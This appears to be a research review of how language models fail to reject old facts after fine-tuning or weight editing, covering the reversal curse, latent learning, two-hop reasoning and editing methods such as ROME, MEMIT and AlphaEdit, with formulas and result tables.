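The multi-verse state is an error only if the relation allows just one answer, and Davidson and colleagues do not say which of their relations do. The prompt that generated the relations included an instruction to check their direction, such as whether the drug cures the disease or the other way round. They describe no check on how many answers a relation allows. The only relation they spell out is the cure for a disease, and a disease can have more than one cure.

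The researchers break down the first learning phase by category, but not the update. It would help to sort the 150 facts by whether their relation allows only one correct answer. If models accepted the old answer less often for offices that only one person can hold at a time than for cures, they would be making some use of that restriction. Equal rates would suggest that they ignore it, and would make the multi-verse state a clearer failure.

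An exclusive relation can also have different correct answers for different years. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies of people who change jobs between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on the dated records in random order could answer questions about any of the years tested. Models trained on the same dated records in chronological order did well on the most recent facts and badly on earlier years. Fine-tuning on a replacement fact resembles chronological training, because the new answer comes after the old one, which no longer appears in the training data.

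Mixing old and new facts in training seems to help here too. The training data in *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) included questions about the old facts alongside the new ones. On questions that named the earlier period, the score was 0.78 after continued pretraining and 0.95 after a modified form of DPO. The sentences used by Davidson and colleagues have no dates, so their models could not associate the old answer with an earlier period.

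After an update, a model might accept Hoibalbali as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari because it once learned that fact, or because it accepts any plausible name proposed as the cure. Davidson and colleagues asked each verification question in two opposite versions, which detects a model that always writes "True". This doesn't detect a model that accepts every proposed cure, because such a model would answer both versions consistently.

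Their control questions don't detect it either. These asked, for example, whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, and the models rejected such claims about as well after the update as before any training. But the models already had plenty of information about malaria. The researchers avoided pairing an invented disease with an unrelated invented drug because such a question has no well-defined answer. That is a reasonable concern when scoring accuracy, but to find out whether the models accept the old answer in particular, a tester only needs to compare how often they answer yes for Hoibalbali and for names that no training sentence linked to the disease. Some of these names should come from other trained facts, in case a model answers yes for any name that appeared in its training.

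Two results give some reason to expect that the acceptance is specific. The models' accuracy at confirming the invented facts rose steadily during the first phase, so they did not accept every such claim from the start. The same researchers also tested deployed models on Billboard chart positions, and those models wrongly accepted a song from a neighbouring week more often than a random one. Still, neither result rules out that training on 1,500 confident statements made the fine-tuned models more willing to accept new claims about the same subjects.

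### What else an update changes

Davidson and colleagues found that new training left most other facts unchanged, at least on their control questions, as one might expect if it barely affects the old "yes". A different training recipe gave almost the opposite result.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts that they verified against Wikidata. Two facts are linked if they share an entity. For each update, they replaced a true fact with a false one, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and trained the model with LoRA on 150 questions and answers about it, mixed with 500 about other things. They then tested the model on facts one to five links away that it had answered correctly before the update, and counted how many it now got wrong.

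Across four models and about 139,000 such checks, 36% of the answers went from right to wrong. The rate was 21% for Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, 34% for Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion, 38% for Qwen 3.5 with 2 billion, and 52% for Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion. Facts were more fragile if many other facts in the network had the same answer. Similar names explain little of the damage, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names had a rate of 64% but made up less than 1% of the total.

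The researchers interpret the errors as spreading along the links between facts, but some of their results suggest more general damage. In a separate test on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, 94% of facts one link away went wrong, but so did 75% of those five links away, where little real connection remains. When they applied 100 CounterFact updates at once, the same model lost 90% of facts that shared no entity with any of the updates. They set aside 50 unrelated questions to check for general damage but report no scores for them. Training that also penalised changes to 100 prompts with popular answers reduced the average share of facts that went wrong in the separate test only from 80% to 68%.

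So how far an update spreads depends heavily on how the developer trains the model, and an update can spread without the model drawing the right conclusions. An update that breaks a third of the surrounding facts might well also stop the model from answering "yes" when asked whether the old fact is true, but the model would not have inferred that the old fact is false. Zhang and colleagues kept only relations with a single or clearly primary answer, such as a country's capital, and left out relations such as a person's children. Asking their updated models whether Paris is the capital of France would therefore have been a fair test of the multi-verse state, but they asked no verification questions about the old answers.

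### How much training a replacement takes

In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) replaced facts on a larger scale. To build Counterfactual YAGO, they took 400 entities from the YAGO knowledge base, spread evenly over four levels of Wikipedia popularity, and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for example, got Slovakia's leader, population and founding date. They then trained Qwen 3 models of several sizes with LoRA on questions and answers about the new facts, and tested them on 1,072 differently worded questions.

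The models needed hundreds of training steps to approach acceptable accuracy, and larger models needed fewer. Crespin and colleagues plot these results as curves but don't list the scores. The step counts aren't directly comparable with those from other experiments, because researchers differ widely on when an update is complete.

| Experiment | What changes | Training | When the update counts as learned |
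|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | 150 invented facts | Full fine-tuning on ten sentences per fact | The model recalls and verifies the new answer |
| Zhao and Zhu | One fact about an invented person | LoRA on a single sentence | The new answer becomes more probable than the old one |
| Zhang and colleagues | Real facts, each given a false answer | LoRA on 150 questions and answers per fact, plus 500 others | The new answer scores highest among a set of candidates |
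| Crespin and colleagues | All the facts about 400 real entities | LoRA on questions and answers | The model gives exactly the new answer to a reworded question |

None of these criteria requires the model to reject the old answer. Zhao and Zhu's criterion is the easiest to meet, because training stops as soon as the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if only slightly. Even by this criterion, the number of steps depended on how the model had learned the old fact. Their smallest models, with 110 million parameters, needed 51 steps if they had seen the biographies in chronological order and 88 if they had seen them shuffled.

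Zhao and Zhu explain this with a formula in which the number of steps is proportional to the initial gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, divided by the size of the first gradient. The chronologically trained models started with a gap 1.27 times as large but a gradient 2.82 times as large. By the formula, they should need about 45% as many steps, but they needed 58%. Davidson and colleagues' models had also learned the old facts just before the update. If the same effect applies to them, it would help explain why their recall switched so cleanly, and would suggest that facts from a shuffled pretraining corpus are slower to replace.

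Crespin and colleagues compare this training with two ways of supplying the new facts from outside the weights. In their own method, KARLA, a fine-tuned model writes a query to a knowledge base whenever it is about to state a fact, and a program inserts the result. After the researchers swapped the knowledge base, KARLA reached 96.1% accuracy without further training. The weights didn't change, so they presumably still contained the old answers. The model falls back on its weights when a query finds nothing.

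The other method puts all the new facts about an entity in the prompt. With a Qwen 3 model of 4 billion parameters, its overall accuracy was 87.3%. Accuracy was 89.1%, 93.2% and 92.3% for the three less popular groups of entities, but 77.8% for the most popular. In one case, the prompt gave "Slūfākiyyūn" as the name for people from Bulgaria, and the model's answer was "Bulgarians". In another, the prompt gave Bulgaria's founding date as 1 January 1993, and its answer was 1 January 1946, which is neither the new date nor the real one.

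Crespin and colleagues conclude that the model is most likely to ignore new information where it is most certain of the old. The drop for popular entities supports this, but it could have other causes. Popular entities tend to have more facts in a knowledge base, so their prompts are probably longer and the right line harder to find. "Slūfākiyyūn" is also an unusual word in an English prompt, and a model might ignore it for that reason. The date is a better example of a model ignoring its prompt, but the wrong answer wasn't the old date either, so it doesn't show that the old fact overrode the new one.

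Zhang and colleagues, who found popular facts easier to corrupt, changed the model's weights and measured how popular the answer was. Crespin and colleagues changed the prompt and measured how popular the subject was, so the apparently opposite effects of popularity may not conflict. A well-known fact could be hard to override with a sentence in the prompt and still easy to damage by training.

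## Controlled experiments on what models fail to infer from fine-tuning

Davidson and colleagues describe the multi-verse state as one case of a broader failure of latent generalisation. Other researchers have studied that failure with better controls, for example by comparing how a model uses the same facts when it learns them through fine-tuning and when it reads them in its prompt. But in the main experiments, the new facts contradict nothing the model learned earlier, so the results apply to replaced facts only by analogy.

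### The reversal curse

The best-known failure of this kind concerns word order. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with 30 rewordings of each. Thirty facts always began with the name, and 30 always began with the description. Another 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such facts hold in both directions.

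The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, did well only in the trained direction. When the training text put the description before the name, the model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for only 0.1% of names. When the training text put the name first, the model gave the right description for 50.0% of names, though descriptions are harder to match word for word, and the right name for 0.0% of descriptions.

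Partial learning could still produce a score of zero, so the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs across four model sizes. The correct name was slightly less likely on average in 11 of the 12 runs, but these are not independent evidence because all the runs used the same facts. Larger datasets, question-and-answer formats and other training settings did not help. However, models could answer the reversed question when the statement was in the prompt.

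Berglund and colleagues suggest that the gradient is "myopic". Training on "A is B" improves the prediction of B from A, but that step does not optimize for predicting A from B later.

Knowing a rule doesn't seem to be enough for a model to apply it to what it learns. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models understood that a relation had an inverse and still failed on reversed questions. The cause was the order in which the training text presented the two related items, and training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal on forward and reversed questions. By analogy, a model might know that a country has only one head of government and still not use that rule when it learns a new name.

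### Recognising a name the model cannot produce

Reversal failures look different when the question includes the answer among its options. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on the same invented celebrities. They then gave the models a description and asked for the name, either as an open question or with four names to choose from. The scores ranged as follows.

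| Training sentences | Open question | Four options (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

After name-first training, the models could recognise a name but hardly ever produce it. After description-first training, they could produce the name but did no better than chance at picking it from a list.

To see why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. At least 70% of the recalled facts began with a name. In one case, the training text said that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" was Uriah Hawthorne, but the model chose Xavier Pendleton and wrote that Pendleton had composed it. The models seem to start from a name in the question and recall what they know about it, which works only if the training sentences put the name before the description.

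This suggests how an old answer could survive an update. Asked "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?", a model that starts from the disease recalls the new drug, Drelmavine, and has a reason to say no. A model that starts from Hoibalbali recalls that it cures the disease, which no update sentence has contradicted, and says yes. Lin and colleagues didn't replace any facts, so this is speculation, but researchers could test it by teaching one group of models the old fact with the drug first and another with the disease first.

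More recent models show the same pattern in a milder form. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Among facts that GPT-5 could complete in their original context, it answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason first narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, none of the 13 models did clearly worse in the reverse direction, and nine did better. Pretraining text may have stated these real facts in both orders, so the milder result doesn't show that newer models learn reversals from text that states a fact in only one order.

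### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two methods by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset or putting all or a large part of the dataset in the prompt. Except for the celebrity sentences, the datasets used invented words so that the model could not already know the answers.

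| Dataset | What the test requires | Fine-tuning compared with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues' celebrities | Naming the person from the description | Near zero, against near-perfect |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Choosing whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp | Worse, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Choosing the valid conclusion | Above chance, but much worse |
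| 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects | Reversals, syllogisms and inferences about barely described categories | Moderately worse on average |

In the celebrity test, the researchers scored four candidate names by their probability, so guessing would have earned 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing, scoring near zero, because it always preferred names it had been trained to produce, and the correct names had appeared only at the start of a sentence. This bias explains part of the failure. Lin and colleagues got far better results by showing the options in the prompt.

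Putting the data in the prompt did not always work better than fine-tuning. A smaller version of the model, Flash-8B, did worse on some tests that way. The larger model also did much worse on the celebrity test with the data in its prompt when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. The study covers only one family of models, and the size of the gap could well differ in others.

Fine-tuning on the collection of articles did produce some correct reversals. If an article states that birds include eagles, the model may infer that eagles are a type of bird from several related facts, partly because other articles mention that eagles have wings. When the only fact the articles gave about a category was which larger category it belonged to, the model struggled to infer anything else about it, even with the data in the prompt.

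Davidson and colleagues replaced isolated facts, whereas a real change of prime minister produces thousands of reports about the new one's speeches, ministers and meetings, which might help a model infer that the old one has left office. Experiments on isolated facts may therefore exaggerate how well old answers survive in practice. But many of those reports would also describe Johnson as the *former* prime minister, which is explicit invalidation, so a better result on real news would not prove that the model had inferred the change on its own.

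#### Writing the inferences into the training data

Because models draw these conclusions well from a prompt, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write them down and added them to the fine-tuning data. One prompt asked for rewordings and reversals of a single sentence, such as "zax are shorter than trillips" for "trillips are taller than zax". Another prompt contained the whole training set and asked for everything that followed from one document combined with the rest.

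Fine-tuning on the expanded data raised the celebrity score almost to the prompt's level, and it often beat the prompt on the articles. The prompt that contained the whole training set generally worked best, though by a small margin.

For a replaced fact, the choice of prompt would matter much more. If a model sees only "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Drelmavine", nothing in the prompt would lead it to mention Hoibalbali. To write "Hoibalbali is no longer the cure", it would also need the old fact in its prompt, and would have to treat the disease as having only one cure. Synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many generated texts built around a new fact, raises the same issue because those texts may not mention the old answer.

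### Learning for one question and not another

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, offer a general account of these failures, arguing that language models mostly lack the ability to learn information before they have a use for it. The name comes from experiments in which rats explored a maze while neither hungry nor thirsty. When the rats were hungry later, they went straight to the food, which showed that they had already learned where it was.

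Their formal sketch uses an input $x$, a task cue $t$ and a correct output $f(x,t)$. For a language model, $x$ could be a document, $t$ a question about it and $f(x,t)$ the answer. The model trains on sequences of the form

$$[x,\; t,\; f(x,t)]$$

The same document could also answer a different question, $t'$, with the output $f(x,t')$. The claim is that training with $t$ does not generally store what the model would need to answer $t'$ later without the document in the prompt. This holds even if the model has learned from other examples how to answer questions like $t'$, and even if it would have answered $t'$ correctly with the document in the prompt. The loss contains $f(x,t)$ but not $f(x,t')$, so training does not directly train the weights to encode the second answer.

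The researchers call this a sketch because ordinary text rarely separates inputs, questions and answers so neatly. They also allow for exceptions where simple associations are enough to find the answer.

In one experiment, small transformers trained from scratch learned 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into other symbols. The training data included the full definition of every codebook and examples of messages encoded with it, but for some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the encoded messages. The models could recite the definitions of those symbols. They could also encode messages with them when the definition was in the prompt, but almost always failed when it wasn't.

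Another test used 20,000 facts about invented entities. The training data included the reversals of 19,800 of them, which showed that the relations were reversible, but the models still scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals.

#### What retrieval adds

The researchers then gave the models an "oracle" memory, which put at least one relevant training document in the prompt before each question, usually with some irrelevant ones. Performance on both tests rose from near zero to a high level. Irrelevant documents alone did not help, and neither did much larger training batches, so the gain came from having the relevant documents in the prompt.

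Models with retrieval also needed training sequences that taught them to make inferences within a prompt. For the reversal test, an eighth of the training sequences did this by presenting a fact and its reversal together. Without those sequences, models with retrieval scored only about 12%, and the equivalent score on codebooks was about 6%. Retrieval also gave smaller gains in harder settings, such as a maze where models had to reach objects that had never been goals during training.

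An oracle always finds the right document, but a real retrieval system may not. After an update, a search for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari could also return both the old document and the new one, and the model would have to determine which was current. These experiments did not include that problem.

### Does the account fit a replaced fact?

For a replaced fact, $x$ could be the sentence "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Drelmavine", $t$ the task of stating the new answer, and $t'$ the task of judging the old answer, Hoibalbali. Training on $t$ would not push the model to store a judgment about Hoibalbali. This is an argument by analogy, since neither study by Lampinen and colleagues replaced a fact. The table compares the example from *Latent learning* with the update case.

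| Condition | Reversal | Predicted result for the reversal | Counterpart for an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained task, sentence in the prompt | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who did Plato teach?" | Correct | The new sentence, then "What is the cure?" |
| Trained task, no sentence | "Who did Plato teach?" | Correct | "What is the cure?" |
| Other task, sentence in the prompt | "Plato taught Aristotle. Who taught Aristotle?" | Correct | The new sentence, then "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" |
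| Other task, no sentence | "Who taught Aristotle?" | Usually wrong | "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" |

The analogy would explain why an update leaves such a confident mistake. A model that has not learned to reject Hoibalbali still has the verdict it learned with the old fact, so it outputs "yes", whereas a model that has not learned a reversal has no learned answer to use and has to guess.

But "Plato taught Aristotle" implies that Aristotle was taught by Plato, whereas the sentence about Drelmavine rules out Hoibalbali only if the relation is exclusive. So a model could reasonably accept Hoibalbali even with the new sentence in its prompt.

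Researchers could check this by taking a model that has learned only the old fact, putting the new sentence in its prompt and asking whether the old answer is correct. If the model rejects the old answer, but accepts it after fine-tuning on the same sentence, the result fits the latent learning account. If it accepts the old answer both times, the problem is not specific to fine-tuning. The model may not treat the relation as having only one correct answer, or it may rely on its weights more than its prompt, as Crespin and colleagues suspected for well-known facts.

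The account must also explain why updated models learn to confirm the *new* answer without practising verification questions. One possible explanation is association, since every update sentence mentions Drelmavine together with the disease, and that might be enough to produce a yes. But every sentence in the earlier training mentioned Hoibalbali with the same disease, so a model that judged by association alone would accept both names, which is the multi-verse state. A simple test of this explanation is to train a model on text that describes a drug as making the disease worse. A model that judged by association would tend to accept that drug too.

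### Training in both directions

If models fail because their training data states a fact in only one direction, developers can train them on the other direction too. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names kept intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. Other methods hide parts of a sentence and train the model to fill them in, so it sometimes has to predict a name from one that appears later in the sentence.

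Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined why hiding words during training works. They compared two methods. One trained a model that reads in both directions to fill in the hidden words. The other gave a left-to-right model a sentence with gaps and trained it to predict the complete sentence. They then repeated the training without hiding the name that the reversed question asks for.

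| Dataset | Reading in both directions | Left-to-right with gaps | Either method, with that name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversals | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The models answered reversed questions only if training had made them predict the missing name from the rest of the fact. So they seem to have learned the reverse direction separately, rather than inferring it from the forward one.

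Measurements inside the models support the same conclusion. The internal state that produced the answer to the forward question was far from the state for the reversed question. A linear classifier also could not distinguish a fact and its reversal from every kind of unrelated pair. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries. However, the distances were averaged over only 20 facts, and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated connection between the two directions.

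If the same holds for updates, a developer who wants the model to reject the old answer would have to train it on that verdict. Success on the trained question might still not show a real revision, because the model could learn to say "no" to "Is Hoibalbali the cure?" as a separate fact and still rely on the old fact elsewhere. Both points are predictions, since Coda-Forno and colleagues did not study verdicts or replaced facts.

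### Training the model to reason from its weights

Developers can train a model to work out an inference when someone asks, instead of adding every inference to the training data. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first fine-tuned it on invented facts, then showed it a few examples of useful reasoning written by another model, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers reached by reasoning. For comparison, they gave other models the same kind of rewards without letting them reason.

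The reasoning model did much better on questions that required combining several facts. On syllogisms, it came close to a model with the full training set in its prompt. It did about as well on a second set of invented facts that it had learned only through ordinary fine-tuning, with no rewards for reasoning about them. Adding written inferences for the first set of facts did not improve results on the second. This transfer to new facts is the clearest advantage of training the reasoning, since a developer who relies on written inferences has to add them for every new fact.

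Pure reversals remained difficult. On the celebrity data, the ordinary fine-tuned model failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model sometimes succeeded by generating candidate names, recalling each person's description and checking it against the question. This avoids reversing the fact, but it works only if the model generates the correct name and checks it reliably. The model often made mistakes in checking, and its accuracy stayed well below that of the model with the data in its prompt.

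Rejecting an old answer may be easier for a model than reversing a fact. The model has to recall the current cure, compare it with the proposed one and apply the rule that there is only one cure. Recall works after an update, and the other steps resemble the multi-step reasoning that improved most. The models in Davidson et al. still accepted the old answer when they reasoned, but they had not been rewarded for this kind of reasoning, so training them on it might help.

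A fair test would need to train and test the model on different facts. Rewarding the model for rejecting an old answer explicitly invalidates that answer, so success on the training facts would show little. If the model also rejected old answers for other updated facts, it would have learned a general habit of checking the current answer first. Without that habit, checking candidates one at a time could even preserve the multi-verse state, because the old and new answers would both pass.

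### When models do combine separate documents

Fine-tuned models can sometimes draw conclusions that no single training document states. In an early experiment recounted in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. When they prompted the model to act as Pangolin, it replied in German. Models could even reply in German when the prompt mentioned only Pangolin's maker, a company called Latent AI, and one document gave Pangolin's language while another named its maker.

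In a more demanding test, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out their reasoning or seeing any of the distances in the prompt. Other models trained on individual coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased.

These successes show that fine-tuning can teach a model more than the text states. But in the city experiment, many documents pointed to the same hidden fact, and knowing it would have helped the model predict them. Knowing that Hoibalbali no longer works doesn't help a model predict sentences about Drelmavine.

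Lampinen and colleagues respond in *Latent learning* that associations may explain the Pangolin result, and that success rates in such studies are usually fairly low. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, found in five language models that the same association mechanism produced correct inferences when the associated concepts were causally connected and false ones when they weren't. Association can link a chatbot to a language or a drug to a disease, but it is less obvious how a model could learn by association that one drug has replaced another.

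*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises earlier findings that the accuracy of a model's deductions from training text rises steadily with the logarithm of its number of parameters, but that models still have difficulty with deductions that combine several statements. The question also has to contain a key term from the relevant training statement, as a verification question about Hoibalbali does by naming the disease.

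*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) shows that a model's ability to combine two facts depends heavily on where it got them. The researchers taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, who was married to whom and where each spouse was born, putting the two facts in separate training examples. The models could recall each fact, but when asked where a person's spouse was born, without being allowed to write out their reasoning, they did no better than chance. This was true even though the training data included hundreds of similar questions with answers. Forcing the model to store the two facts in a suitable order across its layers did not help.

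The same models succeeded when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They could also often combine a fact learned in fine-tuning with one learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

This last result complicates the comparison with updates, because to reject Johnson, a model has to combine a new fact from fine-tuning with a rule about the office that it learned in pretraining. That is closer to the combination that often works than to the one that fails, which suggests that the multi-verse state may not be inevitable, at least for familiar exclusive relations. However, following a link from Kevin to Python to its creator is a different operation from using a rule to reject a name.

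*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes models' failure to combine two facts to fine-tuning, which stores a fact as an answer to output, while the next step of an inference has to read it as an entity. When the researchers wrote facts into the model in the form it reads, it combined them more often than facts it already contained. A similar difference between writing a name and reading it could help explain why the old answer survives.

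## Tests of methods that edit a fact directly in the weights

In fine-tuning, gradient descent determines which weights change. Other methods locate where a model stores a fact and calculate a change to the weights there. For the edited prompt, this usually replaces the old answer more thoroughly than fine-tuning does. But these methods are also designed only to produce the new answer, and tests with other prompts show that the old answer can survive. Edited models often don't even confirm the new answer when asked whether it is true.

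### How ROME writes a fact

The best-known of these methods is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built to test a hypothesis about where GPT models store facts. Each layer of such a model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The researchers added noise to the subject of a sentence, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought back the correct answer. The states that mattered most were the feed-forward outputs of the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

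The last step of a feed-forward layer multiplies a vector by a matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues treat this matrix as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the vector that reaches $W$ when the model has just read a subject's name, and the value $Wk$ contains what the layer has stored about that subject. Suppose an editor wants to change the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari from Hoibalbali to Drelmavine.

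ROME first computes a key, $k_*$, for the disease. The model generates 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, and ROME adds the disease's name after each one. The key is the average of the input vectors to $W$ at the last token of the name.

It then looks for a value that makes the model write "Drelmavine". Gradient descent searches for a vector $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(\text{new} \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

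Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ substituted for the layer's output at that token, $p$ is the prompt "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is", and the $x_j$ are random openings. The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the new answer. The second penalises changes in how the model continues $p'$, "Blue Striped Axzazari is a", so that it still identifies Blue Striped Axzazari as a disease. The best $z$ becomes the new value $v_*$, but no weights have changed yet.

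Finally, ROME looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. If the columns of $K$ are the other keys and $C = KK^T$, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, the solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which is why the update has rank one. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which is exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

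$$(v_* - Wk_*)\;\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

If the fraction is 0.1, the other subject gets a tenth of the change.

The verification question "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" also contains the disease's name. The key there is probably close to $k_*$, so the layer returns something close to the new value. But the search for $v_*$ did not measure its effect on the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so the edit could make either answer more likely or change nothing. If the model instead starts from the name "Hoibalbali", it uses a different key, and ROME is designed to leave the value stored there unchanged.

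### Many edits at once: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, a successor from the same group, handles thousands. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, express most methods of this kind as versions of one objective. With squared distances, it is

$$\min_{\Delta}\; \sum_{i \in \text{edits}} \|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{other}} \|(W+\Delta)k_j - Wk_j\|^2$$

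where $m_i$ is the output that would produce the new answer for edit $i$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta = (M_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^T\,(\lambda C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

with the edited keys and their desired outputs as the columns of $K_1$ and $M_1$, and $C_0$ computed from the other keys in the same way as $C$. Whereas ROME forces its single edit to hold exactly, this solution compromises among all the edits and the facts it should preserve.

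MEMIT also spreads each edit across several neighbouring layers. For each fact, it finds the internal state at the last of these layers that would produce the new answer. It then updates the layers in order, and each update closes part of the gap between the current state and that target. With five layers, the first closes a fifth of the gap, the second closes a quarter of what is left, and so on until the last closes the rest. Each layer's matrix therefore changes less than it would if it stored the whole edit.

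AlphaEdit replaces the penalty on other facts with a restriction. It multiplies the update by a projection $P$ that removes every direction in which the preserved keys lie. For such a key, $Pk_j = 0$, and so

$$(W + \Delta P)k_j = Wk_j$$

If keys had three dimensions and all the preserved ones lay in a horizontal plane, the effect of an edit could depend only on the vertical part of a key. In a real layer, the preserved keys vary at least slightly in almost every direction. AlphaEdit therefore allows changes in the directions where they vary very little, so the protection is approximate.

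None of these formulas includes the old answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* lists it as part of each fact, but ROME doesn't use it to calculate the edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also describes ROME as maximising the new answer's probability, subject to other constraints. As in fine-tuning, the old answer becomes less likely at the edited prompt because probabilities sum to one. No part of the objective covers whether the model judges the old answer true or false.

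The protective terms could even help preserve the old answer. Liu and colleagues explain that editing methods usually sample texts from a source such as Wikipedia and require the edited model to keep its current predictions on them. If one of those texts led to the old fact from the other direction, for example from the drug's name, the objective would penalise the model for no longer predicting it.

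### What a near-perfect success score allows

CounterFact's success score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, however small the difference. The table shows this score and the average difference in percentage points, from Meng and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL. MEND, the last method listed, trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into an edit.

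| Method | Success on edited prompt | Average lead | Success on rewordings | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100.0% | 97.9 | 96.4% | 62.7 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 98.8 | 87.9% | 46.6 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1% | 91.5 | 48.7% | 28.9 |
| MEND | 99.1% | 70.9 | 65.4% | 12.2 |

ROME's lead of 97.9 points on the edited prompt means that the old answer's average probability there is at most about 1%. On rewordings, the lead is 62.7 points, so the old answer's probability could average up to 19%, even though the success score is still 96.4%. The limited fine-tuning scores 99.1% on the edited prompt, but on more than half of the rewordings the new answer is no more probable than the old one.

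Many of these old answers were also weak before any edit. GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer in 22.2% of cases, and the true answer led by only 4.8 percentage points on average. Displacing such answers is therefore little evidence that an edit can displace facts a model knows well.

Liu and colleagues compared this kind of score with an exact match to the new answer. After MEMIT edits, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 90.1% on the Wiki-Counterfact dataset by the probability rule but only 58.0% by exact match. After AlphaEdit edits, the scores were 86.7% and 42.0%. When the exact match failed, the model may have given the old answer or something else.

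### Asking edited models whether an answer is true

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models to judge statements, a task closer to a verification question. They applied nine recent methods to Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. One CounterFact edit changed the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then told the model to answer "True" or "False" to the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English".

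| Method and dataset | Llama 3: gives new answer | Llama 3: accepts it | Qwen 2.5: gives new answer | Qwen 2.5: accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 98.2% | 64.6% | 93.4% | 37.3% |
| AlphaEdit, CounterFact | 95.6% | 76.5% | 86.0% | 31.2% |
| MEMIT, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 32.8% | 69.9% | 14.9% |

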